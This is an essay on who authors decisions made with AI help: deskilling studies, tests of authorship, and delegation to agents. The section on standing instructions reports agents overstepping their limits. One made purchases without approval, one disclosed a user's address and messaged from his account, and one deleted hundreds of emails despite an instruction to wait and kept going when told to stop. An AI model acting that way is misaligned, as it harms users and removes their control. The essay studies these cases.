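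Control over the tool matters too. Otto changes his notebook by writing in it, but the bank can lower the system's cut-off score overnight without telling the officer. If the system were part of her mind, the bank could change part of her mind without her noticing. As with the navigator's compass, the argument is more convincing for a tool that its user knows well, and most convincing for one that she built and can correct, such as an accountant's own spreadsheet.

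### When a lost skill matters

Even without the extended-mind argument, it would be strange to insist that people keep every skill a machine could replace. Calculators have made most people worse at mental arithmetic, and few have reason to mind. Buijsman and colleagues try to say when losing a skill does matter. They define autonomy as the ability to decide and act on values that are significantly one's own, and argue that a person can lose it in one field and keep it in others. Autonomy within a field consists of competence, the ability to make informed judgements in that field, and authenticity, the ability to form one's own values and preferences there.

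On their account, a programmer who loses some of her ability to write code may lose nothing important if she produces better code with AI than she used to alone. Calculators are harmless because they are very reliable, their serious failures are easy to spot, and people learn arithmetic before they come to depend on them. AI systems often lack these advantages. So a lost skill matters more if the person is supposed to catch the system's errors, if she sometimes has to work without it, or if other abilities depend on the skill. For example, people who can't write code may struggle to diagnose a fault in it.

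This means the credit officer can do without knowing how to calculate a repayment schedule by hand, but not as easily without the ability to spot an implausible payslip. Buijsman and colleagues cite interviews in which financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on decision-support systems, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work without support. These are self-reports, but they suggest that people lose important skills as well as unimportant ones.

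They also propose ways to make up for lost skill. Software could warn the officer whenever an applicant is unlike the people in the system's training data, giving her a reason for doubt even if she couldn't judge the file alone. They accept that nobody has yet tested how well such warnings work. They also suggest having people practise regularly without the system, and giving the person and the AI separate tasks. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system each read the scans independently, and a flag from either was enough for a referral. The radiologist kept practising the whole task, and together they detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists.

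Authenticity is another difficulty for the test. In one experiment Buijsman and colleagues describe, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from an AI model biased to one side. They tended to adopt its bias and repeat it later when asked for their own opinion. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, compared with 30% when it didn't. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making more errors after the researchers took it away.

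Suppose that, after two years with the bank's system, the officer turns down seasonal workers unaided because she has seen it recommend refusing hundreds of them. She now meets even the same-option requirement, since she can produce the same refusals herself. But she got the habit from the system, probably without realising it. Being able to decide without a system therefore doesn't show that a person's judgement is independent of it.

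### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known evidence that an ability fades comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction, and found that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez's 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the fall only as a signal worth following up, because it comes from a single study that compared two periods and did not randomise anyone. For example, if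 the doctors chose to use AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas, the rate among the remaining patients would have fallen even if nobody's skill had changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

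| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with AI, but afterwards they did not differ significantly from their starting level. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall to roughly 23% to a rise to roughly 31%. That range only just excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, and the two studies used different measures. AI also didn't help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

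Pedersen and colleagues think the difference may be due to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unassisted rate fell, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A decline that disappears once the AI is gone may mean that doctors look less hard while they are used to having help, but could still do the job if they tried. The unaided-ability test depends only on what a person *could* do, so the Polish doctors might pass it even though their patients were worse off.

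Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found a benefit in a smaller retrospective study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Those who had trained with AI went on to do better colonoscopies on their own than those who had trained conventionally.

### School mathematics

Learners are a different case because they may never acquire the ability. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report a field experiment on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it involved about fifty classes in the autumn of 2023, with four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version whose instructions were designed to protect learning, and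 the rest without AI.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that students performed 48% better while they had the ordinary tutor and 127% better while they had the protective one. When the researchers took the tutors away, students who had used the ordinary tutor did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The protective tutor largely avoided this harm. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that students who used AI were too optimistic about how well they were learning. These students seem not to have known what they couldn't do, which supports the worry about knowing when to do without the system.

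*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in adults after about 15 minutes. Participants solved fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which was removed without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems and the others solved 74%. That gap was exaggerated because Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that filter by copying answers. In a second experiment with 667 people, they instead filtered participants with a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

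How people used the AI seemed to matter. People who mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain part of this. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, so the result probably reflects missed practice and lost patience more than lost ability. In the first experiment, people who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, even though the only benefit of skipping was less effort. Like the Polish doctors, many of them may have been able to do the work but not done it.

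Other results are mixed. *PAUSE* cites an analysis of 3.2 million exercises from an online tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can solve, and later did worse on supervised questions. But *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, found learning gains of 17% with hints written by ChatGPT and about 2% without help. Getting help from an AI system evidently doesn't have to weaken a person's own ability.

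### Essays and the feeling of ownership

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, come closest to measuring authorship directly, because they asked people whether their work felt like their own. Over three sessions, 54 participants wrote essays in three groups, one using ChatGPT, one using a search engine and one using no tools. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written without tools used it. Participants wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity.

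People in the ChatGPT group reported the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes after writing them. They also showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and these remained weaker when they wrote without help in the fourth session. Kosmyna and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. Kosmyna told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that more connectivity isn't simply good or bad, since it can also mean that someone is thinking inefficiently or feels overwhelmed.

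In a comment on that study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that it needed about 159 participants. They note that it contradicts itself about which group quoted better in the fourth session. They also doubt that quoting a sentence shows much, since a writer can understand her argument without remembering its wording. People who used a search engine quoted as well as those who used no tool, so relying on an outside tool can't fully explain the differences in quoting.

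Their most interesting point for authorship is that participants who said their essays didn't feel like their own may simply have been reporting, accurately, that they had written less of them. If so, the feeling is evidence of who did the work on that essay, but not of whether the person could have written a decent one alone. A skilled writer who got help because she was in a hurry could truthfully say that the essay wasn't really hers.

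### Decisions made before the skill faded

Most of these studies measure what people can do *after* a period of using AI, so they bear on those people's later decisions and don't change who made the earlier ones. If the officer judged a file competently in March and has lost the skill by December, the March decision is still hers, because the unaided-ability test concerns what she could have done at the time. She may no longer be able to explain the decision, which matters for whether she can answer for it now, but that falls under the understanding test.

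Conversely, if the bank retrains the officer in January, she doesn't become the author of what she signed in December. A bank that tests its officers only once therefore learns little about decisions they make a year later.

The case is more complicated if, like the dairy operator, she decided just once to follow the system, while she still had her skill. Suppose that in March she compared its recommendations with her own judgement on 200 files and found the system better. But the system changes, and so do the people who apply for loans. By December she can no longer repeat the comparison, so she is relying on a conclusion she cannot update.

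### The plumber's loan

When the officer can only approve or refuse, anyone could produce the options, so the relevant question is whether she could have reached a sound decision alone. The three requirements lead to different results when the system proposes terms for a loan.

The plumber who broke his wrist normally earns €3,000 a month, but the system has recorded €2,000. He already pays €500 a month on other debts, and the bank doesn't let repayments exceed 40% of income. He asks for €12,000 over three years, which would cost him €333 a month if we ignore interest. His total repayments would then be €833 a month, above the €800 limit for his recorded income. The system gives the officer three options: refuse him, lend €9,000 over three years, or lend €12,000 over five. She chooses the €9,000 loan.

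Under the same-option requirement, the decision is hers only if she could have produced that same offer unaided. Working alone, she would have seen that he had €300 a month to spare, multiplied that by 36 and offered €10,800. It would be silly to say that the decision isn't hers just because her figure would have differed from the system's by €1,800.

She easily meets the acceptable-option requirement, because €10,800 is a reasonable offer. An officer who had forgotten the limit or what counts as debt would fail it, and her choice among the three options would be much like the tourist's.

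The missing-option requirement is harder for her to meet. The plumber is back at work on full pay, so the limit on his repayments is really €1,200 and he can afford what he asked for, but none of the three options includes that. An officer who calculated correctly from the recorded income would have made an acceptable offer without noticing what was missing. To notice the gap, she has to know that his income has recovered and doubt a list that looks complete.

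It seems fair to require someone whose job is to judge credit to be able both to make an acceptable offer and to notice that a better one is missing. The patient with the bad knee needs only the second ability. But even an officer who meets both requirements is not the only one with a claim to authorship. If she sets the list aside and approves the full €12,000, the plumber still chose the amount, the head of lending set the 40% limit, and the system gathered the figures that she corrected.

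## The view that there is no single author

The plumber, the officer, the head of lending and the system all shaped the plumber's loan, so it may be a mistake to look for one author. People who think so disagree about why. Some hold that human and machine contributions are often too entangled for the question of who authored a decision to have an answer. Others hold that authorship is a role and an institution decides who fills it. Still others hold that authorship comes in degrees, so several parties can each have some.

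### Contributions that nobody can separate

Suppose the officer and an AI assistant write a rule for lending to self-employed people. The assistant's first draft averages an applicant's income over three years. She says this is harsh on new businesses, so the assistant proposes averaging over two years and requiring a letter from an accountant. She drops the letter because accountants charge for these, and asks whether the more recent year should count for more. The assistant suggests a weighting and she adjusts it. After twelve exchanges the bank has a rule that neither of them started with. The assistant proposed the two-year average, but only because she complained about the three-year one.

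Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, call this problem *unmappability*, the practical impossibility of tracing particular elements of a work to the person or the machine. They argue that an AI agent's steps vary by chance, depend on what came before and adapt to the user's preferences, while the user's thinking adapts to the agent. They think a complete log wouldn't help much because it would show who typed what, but not where an idea came from.

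In 2025, Mukherjee and Chang concluded only that the law may need to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent, for practical reasons. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), they propose a specific rule for copyright. If people have kept reasonable records and still can't separate the contributions, the law should presume that the human who directed the work is its author. To benefit from this presumption, an applicant would have to name that person, keep records such as prompts and edits, and certify that a human reviewed and approved the final version. An opponent could defeat the presumption with clear evidence that the AI system produced the work without meaningful human direction.

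Mukherjee and Chang considered having one rule for works whose parts we can separate and another for works whose parts we can't. They rejected this because people would argue about which kind of work they had, and the rules could treat two similar works differently just because one was easier to trace. But their own presumption applies only when the records fail to separate the contributions, so it seems to lead to the same argument. It also relies on a certificate of final approval, which an officer who approves files without reviewing them could sign as easily as anyone else. Mukherjee and Chang would probably not mind, since they offer the presumption as a workable default and not as a finding about who did what.

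However, our inability to trace a contribution in practice doesn't show that there is no fact about it. We may never learn which of two twins left a footprint, but one of them did. The bank could also learn more than a log would show by restarting the assistant just after the first draft, leaving out the officer's complaint, running it fifty times and counting how often it still proposes two years. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues that breaks the goals of a collaboration into requirements and traces who influenced each one. They found that the AI system may have little influence on the overall direction and more on small decisions, which users don't always notice. Mukherjee and Chang themselves suggest that researchers log many such sessions and estimate the human's part with Shapley values, which seems to assume that there is something to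 estimate.

A defender can make the stronger claim that the decision has no separate shares to measure. A room three metres wide and four metres long has an area of twelve square metres, and there is no fact about how many of the twelve come from its width. If the officer's remarks and the assistant's suggestions combine in this way, no amount of evidence could establish the share of each. Shapley values would still give each a number, but only because they are a rule for dividing a total among contributors.

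I think this view is right about some collaborations, but it matters only if we want to divide the rule between its makers. We can still apply all four tests. Without the officer, the bank would have adopted the three-year average. She could have rejected the two-year average, she can presumably explain why it is fairer, and we could find out whether she would have written a decent rule alone.

### The office of author

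In the United States, law clerks draft many judicial opinions. A judge may change only a few lines of a draft, but the result is still the court's judgment, and the losing side can't complain that the clerk decided the case. On the role view, the judge is the author, whoever composed the reasoning, because she holds the office responsible for deciding and answering for the decision. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) similarly treats authorship in creative work as a position of accountability, which a description of "who did what" doesn't settle.

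A group can hold the role too. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can be an agent with its own judgements, even ones that most of its members reject. Suppose three people at the bank hear appeals. The bank's policy is to lend only if the applicant's income is secure and his debts are manageable.

| | Income secure? | Debts manageable? | Lend? |
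|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the loan itself, it refuses by two votes to one. If it votes on each condition and then applies the policy, it approves. List and Pettit think a group has to do something like the latter to keep its judgements consistent with one another. The approval is then the panel's, although two of its three members disagree with it. The same could happen if Ana were an AI system. The bank would then approve a loan that both humans on the panel opposed, and it would make sense to say that *the bank* decided.

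List and Pettit think a group can be responsible only if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. They also hold that blaming a group doesn't excuse the individuals who acted for it.

An institution that can assign authorship can assign it to someone who did nothing. The bank could declare its chairman the author of every loan, though he has never opened a file, or choose whichever employee would be most convenient to blame. A defender can reply that the role has entry conditions. For example, many medical journals require an author to have contributed significantly to a study's conception or analysis, drafted or critically revised the text, approved it, and accepted responsibility for it. The chairman would meet at most the last two. But then the conditions determine who is eligible, and the institution only chooses among those people.

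Ye's proposal shows what such conditions might look like. It concerns "unowned judgment", where an AI system has shaped a judgement and no person or institution is ready to stand behind it. One example is a reviewer of scientific papers who submits a model's objections without being able to assess them. She is the official reviewer and the journal knows her name, but she can't defend the review. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML tried to police this by using hidden prompts to detect reviewers who broke a ban on AI, and it rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye objects that detection shows a model took part but not whether the reviewer could defend the review.

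Ye proposes that institutions pick out the judgements that matter, such as whether a paper is new, and require somebody to be able to explain each one, endorse it, respond to challenges and correct it if it is wrong. This is close to the understanding test, with an added duty to correct errors. The role view adds that the institution chooses where the test applies. A journal could require a human to take responsibility for the verdict on a paper, regardless of who wrote the sentences.

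### More or less an author

Walton's view that authorship comes in degrees has some support in ordinary opinion. *What Makes Creation Human?* cites a 2025 study by Formosa and colleagues in which people attributed less authorship to a human creator the more outside help the creator had, and this didn't depend entirely on whether the helper was a human or an AI. According to *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025), how writers credit an AI system depends on the type and amount of its contribution and on how much initiative it took, though they credit AI far less often than they credit human collaborators.

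Degrees of authorship also make it easier to describe the applicant with three defaults. The officer and the system each had enough reason to refuse him, so each can have a large share in the refusal, and the shares need not add up to one.

Treating authorship as a matter of degree requires a way to measure each party's contribution. One candidate is Douer and Meyer's causal share. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) lists others from research on machine translation, including HTER, which compares the number of edits to a machine's draft with the length of the text, and measures of time and mental effort. These measures can give different results. Suppose the system drafts a 200-word refusal letter. One officer replaces 60 words to make it politer. Another spends half an hour on the file and changes three words, which turns the refusal into an approval. The first officer contributed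 twenty times as much by number of edits, but the second contributed far more by time spent or effect on the applicant.

We can't choose between these scales without already knowing what makes someone an author, which is what the scale was supposed to tell us. People also don't seem to use any one of them consistently. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that people don't judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone. Mukherjee and Chang reject dividing royalties by contribution for a related reason. They argue that lawyers would end up fighting over stand-ins such as edit counts, which users could inflate.

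A defender can say that a rough scale is good enough, as it is for baldness. Courts also put percentages on responsibility. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues note that a US judge assigned 67% of the blame for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill to BP, which had leased the rig. But a court dividing damages needs a figure in order to share out the money. A refused applicant wants to know whom to ask for the reasons, and "67% the officer" doesn't tell him. Some scientific journals avoid the problem by listing what each contributor did, without working out shares.

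### How observers divide responsibility

When people rate a human and an AI system separately, their answers follow a fairly clear pattern. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants read about a human and an AI system who both played a part in hacking bank accounts, then rated each from 0 to 100 for causing the losses. The researchers recruited 159 people for one experiment, which varied how much the AI system chose for itself. They recruited 160 for the next, which swapped the roles so that the AI system gave the instructions and the human did the hacking.

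| What happened | Human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack banks, and it does | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks AI for money, and it chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 |
| AI tells human to hack banks, and he does | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks human for money, and he chooses hacking | 93 | 27 |

If the instructions specified hacking the banks, participants saw the human as the main cause whether he gave the order or followed it. If the instructions left the method open, participants saw whoever chose the hacking as the main cause. Letting the AI system choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Participants assigned blame in the same way.

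Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party. For the case in the top row, their estimates for the human and the AI system were nearly the same, yet they rated the human 20 points higher as a cause. They evidently did not judge causation by the difference test alone.

Gantman and colleagues found something similar with no AI involved. They told 144 people about an oil spill modelled on Deepwater Horizon. Participants rated blame on a scale of 0 to 100, giving 79 to the company that made the decisions about installing the rig, 61 to the company that installed it, and 46 to the rig's owner.

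Other results are harder to explain by who chose what. In a variation on the hacking study, another group was told the same story, but with the AI system described as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his causal rating was 25, compared with 51 in the original version, even though he had done the same thing in both.

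Describing a device as "AI" can also change responsibility ratings. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that could warn him of danger by voice or by shaking the steering wheel. The assistant was on in some versions and off in others, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the assistant 47 points higher if it had been on, and the driver 28 points lower. In a second study, the researchers told 194 people about a crash involving a warning device without AI. Participants rated the device 14 points lower if it had been on, a difference the researchers did not count as significant. Yet participants in both studies described the device as a tool.

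The AI assistant also received more credit than blame. When it was on and the driver avoided the crash, its rating was about equal to his and 86 points higher than when he crashed. Bahrami suggests in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* that people relax their standards for giving credit when no harm results. But the participants may have been judging sensibly, because a warning that the driver acts on helps prevent a crash, while a warning that fails doesn't cause one.

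### Signing a postcard that an AI system wrote

People are no more consistent about their own work. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people produced postcards in four ways. They wrote one themselves, and for the others they edited, chose or simply received text from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. When asked who each postcard should belong to, they placed all three kinds of AI postcard much closer to the AI system than the one they had written. They then published the postcards on a website with a box for the author's name. For each kind of AI postcard, six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the box, and most gave only their own name.

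People who felt more in control of a postcard also felt more ownership of it. In a second study of 96 people, participants were more willing to say that a text belonged to a ghostwriter if they thought the ghostwriter was human.

This gap between feeling and signing needn't be dishonest. Someone who buys a birthday card with a printed verse signs it to show who is sending the greeting, and nobody thinks she is claiming to have written the verse. The participants may have signed for the same reason, as the role view would suggest, while their sense of ownership reflected how much of the text they had produced. However, 13 of the 30 thought that disclosing AI help should be mandatory, so they can't all have regarded the signature as harmless.

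Whose name people sign may also depend on how they expect others to react if they disclose using AI. One participant expected people to take offence if they thought he couldn't be bothered to write to them himself. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms in which journalists were reluctant to tell colleagues they used AI because it might look lazy. If these journalists put only their own names on an article, that is weak evidence that they consider themselves its only authors.

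### What people's judgements are evidence of

Judgements like these show what people mean by words such as "responsible" and "author". If most people hold whoever chose to hack the banks responsible, a test that always picks whoever pressed the last button doesn't match the ordinary idea of responsibility. These judgements matter most for the role view, because a role exists partly because other people recognize it. If everyone treats a signed postcard as the signer's message, she is its author in the sense that matters to the recipient. And the best way to find out whether someone *feels* that a text is hers is probably to ask her.

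These tests can't show who did what in an actual decision. The participants knew who had chosen to hack the banks because the researchers told them, but nobody can tell the bank's auditor what the officer was thinking. A rating also can't accurately measure what the user did if it halves when someone describes the software differently.

Blame is a particularly poor guide to authorship. *Owning Decisions* adopts Shoemaker's distinction between accountability and attributability, and blame belongs only to accountability. The hacking and oil-spill stories both involve serious harm, so participants had something to blame people for, but nobody did anything wrong in refusing the man with three defaults. If a survey found that people blame neither the officer nor the system for refusing him, we still would not know which of them made the decision.

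## Cases on which the tests disagree

We can compare the four tests on cases whose facts we set, though surveys about imagined decisions can't show who made a real one. Each of these seven cases concerns a single decision, since the same person may pass a test on one decision and fail it on the next.

1. The careful officer reads a loan file, decides to refuse, and then finds that the system recommended refusal.
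2. An equally competent officer signs the same recommendation without opening the file.
3. A temp who has never assessed a loan rolls a die for each file and reverses the recommendation on a six. She rolls a six and approves an applicant whom the system would have refused.
4. A patient with a torn knee ligament reads an AI system's list of treatments and understands the case for each. She chooses physiotherapy, although the system ranked surgery first.
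5. An officer whose bank forbids departures reads a file, agrees that the applicant should be refused, and explains the refusal to him in her own words.
6. An interviewer scores a job candidate. Software adds her score to his test result and rejects him.
7. A woman tells an AI agent to "handle my inbox", and it accepts an invitation to a meeting for her.

| Who | Difference | Veto | Understanding | Unaided ability |
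|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer who signs unread | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Temp with the die | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Patient | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officer who can't depart | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interviewer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Inbox owner | No | No | No | Yes |

The careful officer and the one who signs without reading the file differ only in understanding, since both could have judged it alone but only the careful officer did.

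The temp passes two of the four tests, because she gave the applicant his loan and could have left the recommendation alone. But rolling a six is no reason to lend to him in particular. An experienced officer who decided by rolling a die would also pass the unaided-ability test, and so would pass three of the four tests without thinking about the applicant.

The patient passes the difference test only because she turned down surgery, the system's first choice. If she had weighed the same facts and preferred surgery, she would have failed it. She fails the unaided-ability test because she couldn't have listed the treatments herself, although she might have noticed that one was missing.

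The officer who can't depart passes the understanding test because she judged the file and would have refused for the reasons she gave, much as Frankfurt's Jones acts for his own reasons while Black stands by. This verdict is the most disputable, since one could say that the decision rests on the bank's rule and her explanation plays no part in it. If she disagreed with the refusal, she would be writing as the bank's advocate and would fail. The bank couldn't tell from her letter whether she agreed, since people can sincerely defend choices they never made. Her answer is also less useful to the applicant than the careful officer's would be, because if he proves that his income figure is wrong, she can admit it but can't give him the loan.

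In the interviewer's case, the candidate scored 45 out of 60 on the test and she gave him 20 out of 40 for the interview, for a total of 65, which is below the pass mark of 70. Without an interview, the software would have scaled his test result to 75 out of 100 and passed him, so her score caused his rejection. She can explain her score but not the rejection. She has hired people for years and could have judged him without the software.

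It is harder to say whether she had a veto. In one sense she could have changed the outcome, since a score of 25 would have saved him. But she knew neither his test result nor the pass mark, and the version of the veto test that Naumov and Tao adopt counts only a strategy the person knows. A scoring guide could remove even her theoretical power to change the outcome, for instance by fixing the score at 20 for anyone who can't describe a project he led.

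This case matters because the difference test otherwise comes close to implying the veto test. Someone who made the outcome different from the system's, and who knew she was free to go along with the system, could have changed it by going along, which would have produced the system's outcome. The temp and the patient could have done this. The interviewer couldn't, because the software doesn't accept blank scores and she couldn't know which score would have had the same effect as leaving her out.

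### Passing one test and failing another

One case in which someone passes one test and fails another shows that passing the first doesn't guarantee passing the second. Each cell below names a person who passes the test on the left and fails the one at the top.

| Passes | Fails difference | Fails veto | Fails understanding | Fails unaided ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | – | Interviewer | Temp | Patient |
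| Veto | Careful officer | – | Officer who signs unread | Patient |
| Understanding | Careful officer | Officer who can't depart | – | Patient |
| Unaided ability | Careful officer | Officer who can't depart | Officer who signs unread | – |

Every cell in the table has a name in it, so none of the tests implies another. Passing three doesn't guarantee passing the fourth either. The patient fails only the test of unaided ability, the careful officer only the test of difference, and an experienced officer with a die only the test of understanding. The interviewer would fail only the veto test if she had the scoring guide, knew how the software combines the scores, and agreed with the result.

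In practice, the tests may still tend to agree. Someone who can judge credit on her own probably understands more of the files she signs, as the programming experiments suggest. But a bank that checks only its officers' competence and infers the rest will miss a competent officer who signs files without reading them.

### A standing instruction to an agent

*The Interposition Problem*, Stefano Valente's proposal for EU rules on AI agents, gives the example of an agent that manages a user's inbox. The agent sorts the mail and drafts replies, then treats one message as urgent and answers it, which commits the user to something. Valente holds that the user authorised the agent, but that the agent authored the commitment. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) analyses terms of service and finds that software companies tend to take the opposite view, treating an agent's behaviour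 as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did on its own.

Each view fits one of two decisions. The woman's decision to hand over her inbox passes all four tests. The verdicts in the table are for a separate decision, accepting the meeting. She fails the understanding test because she doesn't know the meeting exists, so Anscombe's question "Why?" doesn't apply. She passes only the test of unaided ability, since she could have answered the email herself.

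The result of the difference test again depends on what we remove. If we remove her instruction, the agent never starts and nobody accepts the invitation. But the test as defined leaves the system running without her, and a running agent accepts the invitation.

The inbox owner could have kept the job for herself, but that may not have given her a veto, because she may not have known that "handle" included saying yes to people. Naumov and Tao's dean was responsible for whatever her committee chose because she could have made the choice herself, but unlike the inbox owner, she knew which question she was passing on.

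Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). The agent accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, it sent him a message from Robb's account saying that Robb was there. Robb had granted an "always allow" permission but mistakenly thought the agent would still check with him before accepting an offer. He could have prevented the sale but didn't know he needed to step in.

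In other cases the user had asked for a say and didn't get it. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes Annica Benning, who asked an agent to suggest replacements for a swimsuit she had returned. It sent her an approval link, which she says she never approved, and then bought a bikini anyway. She believes this happened because the link was a safeguard only for credit cards and she was paying with store credit. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and do nothing until she approved. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, which caused it to lose her instruction. It deleted or archived hundreds of emails. Messages from her phone didn't stop it, so she had to run to the computer and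 shut it down.

Yue clearly did not author the deletions. It is less clear whether Robb authored the sale, because his permission covered it but he did not intend it. Muse also suggested that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item, and that offer was plainly not his.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that they regretted delegation more when the agent acted without authority than when its output was wrong. So the inbox owner could reasonably object to the acceptance even if she would have accepted the invitation herself.

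How much of the acceptance belongs to her depends largely on how much her instruction settled. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that vague instructions leave an agent more discretion over how it carries out a task. Suppose she had written, "Accept any client who asks for an hour on Tuesday afternoon", and a client asks for three o'clock that day. She can then explain and defend the acceptance without having seen the email. To check whether an instruction settled a decision, we can imagine giving it to two competent human assistants. Given this one, both would accept the Tuesday client. If she had told them only to handle the inbox, one might accept and the other might ask her first, so that instruction wouldn't have settled the decision.

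It doesn't follow that the agent decided to accept, in the sense that makes a decision someone's own. Porter and colleagues deny that outcomes can be attributable to an AI system, and on their view the acceptance may have no author. Valente could reply that he means only that the agent selected the commitment, which is true.

Valente argues against the obvious remedy of having the agent ask before every action, because users would soon approve everything without reading it. The inbox owner would then be in the same position as the officer who signs without reading. If she received 200 emails a day and spent five seconds on each approval, she would click for about a quarter of an hour and read almost nothing. Valente would let agents handle small, reversible matters alone and ask about the rest. He would also ban some actions outright, such as signing binding contracts or ending important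 relationships, even if the user consents.

The ban is hard to justify as it stands. People already authorize lawyers and relatives to sign contracts for them, so Valente needs to show why an AI agent should be different. Yue's case suggests that one reason might be reliability, since a large pile of letters rarely makes a relative forget an instruction to wait. But this reason would weaken as agents improved.

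### Conflicts that better design can't remove

Some disagreements between the tests would survive in a bank with good software and conscientious staff.

Suppose the system is right on 98% of files, so it makes 20 mistakes in 1,000, and a regulator who wants officers to make a difference demands at least 50 departures. Even an officer who finds all 20 mistakes must then reverse 30 correct recommendations, so the bank makes 30 mistakes instead of the 20 it would have made without her. In general, if officers depart from the system's recommendation on more than twice as many files as the system gets wrong, the bank makes more mistakes than the system would alone. The limit is 40 files per 1,000 for this system and 4 for one that is right 99.8% of the time.

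A real officer would do worse than this. The officer described earlier, who is right on 90% of files alone, is right in only 18 of her 116 or so disagreements with such a system. If she can't tell which 18 and departs from the system in 50 of these cases, she will correct about 8 mistakes and add about 42, leaving the bank with 54 mistakes.

So a sensible user's causal share shrinks as the system improves. Douer and Meyer warn that people who add little to an advanced system may lose motivation or interfere too much, and that either would probably make the results worse. They think we will have to choose between removing the human and limiting the automation, because keeping people beside ever better machines may serve only to satisfy a rule. Better design can help the officer find the system's mistakes, for instance by giving her time to phone an applicant's employer, but the system makes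 only 20.

This argument depends on each file having a right answer. The patient can reject the system's first choice without making a mistake, because the best treatment for her depends partly on what she wants. Demanding a difference therefore leads to more mistakes when the person and the system are estimating the same fact than when the person supplies the aims.

Understanding good advice also reduces the difference that a user makes. Suppose the system gives no reasons, and the officer departs from its advice on 60 files and is right on 15 of them. The bank then makes 50 mistakes, 5 by the system that she missed and 45 of her own. Now the system shows its reasons, such as unpaid rent that she had overlooked, and she withdraws her 45 bad objections. She understands more and the bank makes only 5 mistakes, but her departures fall from 60 to 15. Hiding the reasons would raise her departures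 to 60 again, but it would also bring back the 45 mistakes. If the system were poor, understanding its reasons would lead her to depart from it more often, because she would see more to object to.

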